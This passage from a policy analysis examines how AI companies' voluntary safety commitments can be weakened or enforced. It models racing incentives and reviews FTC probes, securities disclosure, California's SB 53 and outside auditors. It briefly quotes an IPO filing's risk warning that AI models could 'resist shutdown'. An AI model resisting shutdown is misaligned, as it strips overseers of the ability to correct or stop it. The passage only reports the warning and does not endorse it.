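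Vague wording lowers q. In the White House Accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers of controls, so a company that adopted none could still say that it believed it should. The companies used "will" for their promise to meet regularly. By law, the agreements that CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, makes with companies must be verifiable and enforceable. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former member of CFIUS, argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove them false.

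Vagueness can also weaken a rival's promise, because a company that can't tell what another has committed to has little reason to expect restraint, and p falls. Press accounts of the same essay by Amodei differed. Mathur wrote of a delay to the next model's pretraining, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote of a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both may be accurate, but a competitor planning its own schedule would need to know which steps Anthropic was holding back, and for how long.

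### What a competitor clause does

A competitor clause lets a company race without breaking its promise once its rival does. The company then gets 3 instead of 0 when the rival races, so it no longer risks restraining alone. Its only remaining temptation is to race while the rival restrains, which is worth 10 instead of 8. The company therefore does better by keeping its promise whenever F is greater than 2, however little it trusts its rival. If L is 4, this holds for any q above 0.5.

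So the clause can make a promise easier to keep, and companies that ask for one are not necessarily looking for a way out. But the clause doesn't help when detection is poor, since at q = 0.5 the company still has no reason to keep the promise.

The calculation also assumes that the company can see what its rival is doing and respond immediately. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a slowdown would need tools to verify that it was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Without such tools, a company may not learn that a rival has been racing until the rival releases a model. That delay would do more harm among American developers, who are often only a few months apart, than between American and Chinese developers, whose usual gap Mathur puts at six to 12 months.

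Poor information also makes the clause easy to abuse. Suppose a company races first and claims its rival started it, and half the time nobody can disprove the claim. Then q falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and F falls to 1.4, so the company races. Its rival can then truthfully invoke its own clause and race too without breaking its promise, and both end up with 3.

Much depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI's framework requires the company to confirm that the risks have changed before it adjusts its safeguards, so in doubtful cases the safeguards should stay. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if the company has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so in doubtful cases it need not delay. If companies rarely know much about one another, a clause like Anthropic's will excuse them from delaying most of the time.

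### Should a promise be easy to change?

Companies write safety thresholds before they have the evidence to set them well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The best cap on danger depends on how productive the safety research is, which nobody knows in advance, so a company that fixed its rules now would be guessing. If the research is very productive, a short delay adds a lot of protection, and even a strict cap slows development only a little. If it isn't, the same cap could stop development for a long time without making the next model much safer.

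*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, makes a similar case for voluntary commitments in general. It argues that detailed rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive, and that the White House Accord lets industry and government adapt as AI changes. But it expresses doubt about how well such an opt-in arrangement can govern AI in the long term.

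The argument for making promises hard to change comes from time inconsistency. If everyone expects a company to change its promise when keeping it becomes expensive, the promise has no effect on anyone else's plans. Rivals won't restrain themselves, and regulators would be unwise to rely on the promise. The company also loses a way to bind itself that it may later want, because employees who ask for a delay can no longer say the policy requires one.

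Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different reasons for changing a promise. New evidence about how dangerous a model is should be able to move a threshold in either direction. New evidence about how much keeping the promise would hurt the company is a much weaker reason, because the company made the promise for situations in which restraint would hurt it. Many revisions rest on both kinds of evidence, and a company under pressure will tend to present the second kind as the first. Anthropic's collective-action argument is a harder case because it concerns harm to the public as well as to the company.

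### Options between the two

Economists faced the same choice after 1977. Kydland and Prescott considered long-run rules that would be difficult to change, but such rules leave a government unable to respond to shocks. According to the Nobel Prize's account, later research focused on who makes the decision. New Zealand, Sweden and Britain, among others, passed laws that gave independent central bankers control of monetary policy and a stated goal of stable prices. The bankers can still change interest rates when conditions change, but politicians can't.

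**Outside consent** would apply this idea to safety frameworks. A company could revise its thresholds only if an independent body agreed that the new version protected people as well as the old one. Rost notes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no external body could even object. A legislature backs a central bank, but a company could abolish a body it had set up itself. The arrangement would need a rule that the company can't replace the body or drop the consent requirement without the body's agreement.

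**Notice periods** can give a company reason to keep its promise even when nobody punishes a revision. Suppose a company must publish a weaker version long enough in advance for its rival to respond. Rewriting the promise then brings 3 instead of 10, because the rival will be racing too by the time the change takes effect. Keeping the promise brings 8p, so the company does better to keep it whenever p is above 0.375. The period would have to be long compared with the few months that separate the leading companies, and a company whose rival was already racing would be bound by its promise until the period ended. Notice also does nothing to prevent secret breaches. A company could get some of the same effect by applying a weaker version only to models whose training starts after publication, which would stop it from loosening a rule for a model it was about to release.

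**Stated grounds for change** are easier to adopt. The company lists in advance what would justify a revision, such as a test that turned out to measure the wrong ability, and what wouldn't, such as a missed deadline. Anthropic's promise about easing its Roadmap goals is a mild version of this. A determined company can still change its policy, but critics can ask which of the listed reasons applies.

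**Promises that tighten automatically** require a company to act to avoid a stricter rule, rather than to adopt one. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in capabilities research could work like this. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If the wait doubled each time AI progress became twice as fast, it would reach 56 days after two doublings, close to the 60 that Amodei wants as a legal minimum. The weak point is the measure of progress, which Anthropic redefined twice in 2026. To make the rule firm, the company would have to let someone else calculate that measure or agree not to change the formula while a model was approaching the trigger.

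## Which laws and checks can hold a company to a voluntary commitment?

Three kinds of US law limit a company's freedom to go back on a voluntary commitment. Consumer protection laws forbid it to mislead customers, securities laws forbid it to mislead investors, and a few state laws require AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company can also let an outsider measure its progress, but it can usually cancel that arrangement.

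| Law | Who can use it | What they must prove | Use on AI safety promises by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An investigation, with no charges announced |
| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general, and often consumers | Broadly the same, with variations | Suits over claims that ChatGPT is safe |
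| Securities Act, Section 11 | Investors who can trace their shares to the offering | A seriously false or misleading statement in the registration documents | Apparently none |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5 | The SEC and investors | A seriously misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show reliance and loss | Apparently none |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company broke its own framework, failed to publish a required document or misled people about the risks | An allegation, but no public case |

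### Promises to customers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose an AI company falsely states that it logs every internal use of its unreleased models. The dispute would be about whether the claim is material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but the company could reply that people who use a chatbot to plan meals don't choose it for its internal logs. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had used the claim to sell its product to hospitals.

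The FTC would find it harder to challenge "we will log every use" as deceptive than "we log every use", because a company can make a promise honestly and change its mind later. The FTC would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after it stopped acting on it. Deception law is therefore better suited to promises that companies quietly abandon than to those they openly withdraw.

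In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway had promised not to share its customers' information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The change was unfair because customers had handed over their data under the old terms. Revising an AI safety framework rarely affects customers this way, since a subscriber who dislikes the new version can cancel. Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment openly, so it would be very hard to call that change deceptive.

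A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each 50-page subpoena asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but didn't name them.

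The FTC has asked for both marketing material and incident records, so it can compare what the companies claimed with what happened. It hasn't said which claims interest it. At the start of October, it also hadn't said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

The Cato Institute notes that the FTC might also punish companies that break the White House Accord, because they made their commitments publicly. But it asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit. It argues that without answers, the government has wide latitude to impose sanctions with little justification. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task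 force. He therefore has a part both in running the Accord and in any case based on it.

Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. That concern is reasonable, given Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration. However, the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, and both companies had disclosed serious incidents, so the agency had ordinary reasons to investigate them.

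State officials have gone further than the FTC. On 14 October eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, and Florida had sued in June. The October suits allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

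These suits are mainly about what OpenAI told families about its product, rather than what it promised in its Preparedness Framework. But according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would in effect be a pause commitment that OpenAI couldn't rewrite. Courts seem unlikely to order this as a remedy for misleading claims about a chatbot, and judges may doubt that they can decide what counts as aligned.

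### Promises to investors

Until late 2026, public investors had few ways to sue Anthropic or OpenAI over safety claims, because neither company had listed its shares. Anthropic changed this by describing its safety policy in its registration documents. If those documents contain a seriously misleading statement, people who bought shares in the offering can sue under Section 11 without proving intent to mislead. Anthropic's directors can also be held personally liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

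Courts treat a company's statements of fact differently from its statements of aims. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders over its code of ethics, which its chief executive had broken. The court held that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't amount to a claim that everyone follows it. By that reasoning, investors would struggle to sue Anthropic for missing a Roadmap target that the company explicitly calls a goal. They could much more easily challenge a false statement that a particular safeguard was already running.

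Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold for automated AI research falls in between, because it rests partly on expectations about future models. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* ruling, an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company doesn't hold it, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. Companies usually have legal protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. Anthropic therefore had good reason to describe the threshold carefully.

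The law also discourages a company from describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. The same appeals court let investors pursue claims that Alphabet and Facebook had described data problems as risks after they had occurred. This may explain why, as Zinner found, Anthropic's filings changed from warning that the company might miss an acceleration in its research to admitting that it had missed one.

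Disclosure is a limited check on conduct, however, because securities law requires Anthropic to tell the truth about its safeguards but doesn't require the safeguards to be good. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing is about risks, including that its models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that the models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. An investor who has read these warnings would find it hard to claim later that the danger wasn't disclosed.

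Investors must also have lost money to sue, and a broken safety promise may not cause a loss. A company that secretly cut short Anthropic's 14-day wait might release its next model sooner and see its shares rise. Shareholders are more likely to sue after an incident becomes public and the share price falls, which is too late to prevent the incident. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day its training delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

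Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposes a more direct use of securities law in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many public companies must also have an auditor verify them. Zhang would apply similar rules to critical AI safety controls. She also expects ordinary people whose pensions depend on AI companies to press for better safety. They may, but they would also profit if those companies won the AI race, so their interests are less clear than she suggests.

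### State laws that make the framework binding

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It addresses safety frameworks directly, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must do the following:

- Write and publish a framework that covers subjects such as its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally.
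- Follow that framework, and review it at least once a year.
- Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

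Each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The company still decides how strict its framework is. If it promises to hold back any model that crosses a threshold, it breaks the law by releasing one, unless it first replaces the promise with a weaker one and justifies the change. It has 30 days after the change to give that justification, so it could loosen a rule on 1 June, release a model on 8 June and explain the change on 1 July. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on timing, because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect.

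The duty to give reasons still has some force. xAI rewrote its framework on 30 June 2026 and dropped its numerical test for dishonesty, and Zhu could not find an explanation. If that was a material change to the framework xAI relies on for SB 53, the law required xAI to publish a justification by the end of July. xAI may have published one somewhere Zhu didn't look, but the attorney general could easily ask whether it did.

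A company may also have more than one framework. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from the policy, including those of SB 53. It also defines catastrophic risk as something like an existential threat, whereas California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. So SB 53 may not require Anthropic to keep a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers what the company says about catastrophic risk anywhere.

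New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets higher penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, which address a weakness in the California law. California's attorney general mostly has to learn of a broken promise from public documents, incident reports or employees. An auditor could find, for example, that a company had skipped a test its framework requires, even if nothing had gone wrong as a result.

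No court had publicly applied any of these laws to a safety framework by early December. The best-known allegation under SB 53 is still the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

Congress could also override the state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Tech Trenches reports that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A company's breach of its own framework would not by itself have been grounds for a halt.

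### Checks that don't depend on a court

Companies can also let other people check them without a law. Anthropic's policy has some of the most detailed arrangements.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | What the checker may publish | What follows an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board approval of policy changes | Shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect the directors | What managers share, including Risk Reports | Normally nothing | The board can refuse; the trust only advises on policy changes |
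| Staff reports | Nobody; any employee can report | What the employee's work reveals | Safety concerns, but not company secrets | The company investigates and updates the board every quarter |
| External review of Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | All or part of a nearly unredacted report | Its assessment, without confidential details | Readers learn of it, but Anthropic can proceed |
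| Yearly procedural review | Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Staff, systems and records, within agreed limits | Findings, without confidential details | The same as for an external review |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | The company | The company's internal controls | No public report required | The board committee must see that the company fixes problems |

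Only the board can stop a company from changing its policy, and it is the check closest to management. Mowshowitz thinks the Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that Anthropic warns in its filing that its structure may make it hard for shareholders to replace directors. That could protect directors whether they delay a profitable model or release a dangerous one.

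**Staff** see things that outsiders would not know to ask about. Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect people who report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost their shares in the company for criticizing it.

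SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. That provision doesn't cover other employees, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation. Breaking a framework is such a violation, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its own.

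**External reviewers** receive Anthropic's Risk Report within a week of its board and trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. They judge whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether the redactions are justified. For now, the company can make its decision before they finish, though it hopes to have them review the report before the board does. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic over a model already in use but would not by itself delay the model's release.

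The **yearly procedural review** covers whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy, and explicitly excludes whether the results were good. A reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time, that the right people approved it, and that the board received its quarterly updates, even if the report was badly wrong about the danger. Outside certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program similarly focused on procedures, and economists found no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

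**Embedded evaluators** can examine substance but can't always publish what they find. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. They also have no power to halt a training run. Their strongest response is to publish their disagreement, or to leave and explain why.

### Vague promises, friendly auditors and small fines

Lawyers who expect a promise to be enforced have a reason to make it vaguer. Online platforms similarly dropped almost a third of their commitments before the EU attached audits to its disinformation code. SB 53 requires a company to address certain subjects, but the company can describe its approach in general terms. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a company had violated a threshold such as "a model that makes an attack significantly more likely".

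Legal duties can make a company's promises about the future vaguer, but liability for omissions can also lead it to disclose more about the present. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the company had met its threshold for automated AI research, so investors learned this from a filing subject to securities law. A law requiring a minimum of specific content, such as a named test and a number for each threshold, would limit how vague those promises could be.

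Auditors have a different weakness because the company usually picks and pays them. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent AI assessment, and The Korea Times reports that Accenture will match that amount. More trained assessors would be useful, as few exist, but an assessor whose business depends on one developer's money has a reason to go easy on that developer. Anthropic's rules for its external reviewers already exclude teams that rely entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

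There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In Gujarat, an Indian state where factories hired their own pollution auditors, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with the regulator. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. This would be harder to do for AI, because only a few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models and a secretive company would object to an auditor chosen at random.

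The Cato Institute argues that letting developers choose avoids the problems of government licensing. Financial auditing offers a compromise. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, the auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and a public board inspects auditors. The Accord's board committees could hire auditors without any new law.

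The third difficulty is that state fines are small relative to revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company earns SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation in about eight minutes and New York's $3 million maximum in about 24. A fine of 3% of yearly turnover under the EU's AI Act would be about $2 billion. A court could count several violations in one episode, but a company that gained months on its rivals by breaking a promise might still consider the fine worth paying.

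Investors can claim much larger sums. Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's share offering at $81 billion. If the shares fell 10% below the offering price because of a misleading statement about safety, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion, although most such cases settle for a small fraction of the possible damages.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order that the company must obey. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. FTC orders often last 20 years, and a company can't change one by publishing a new version.
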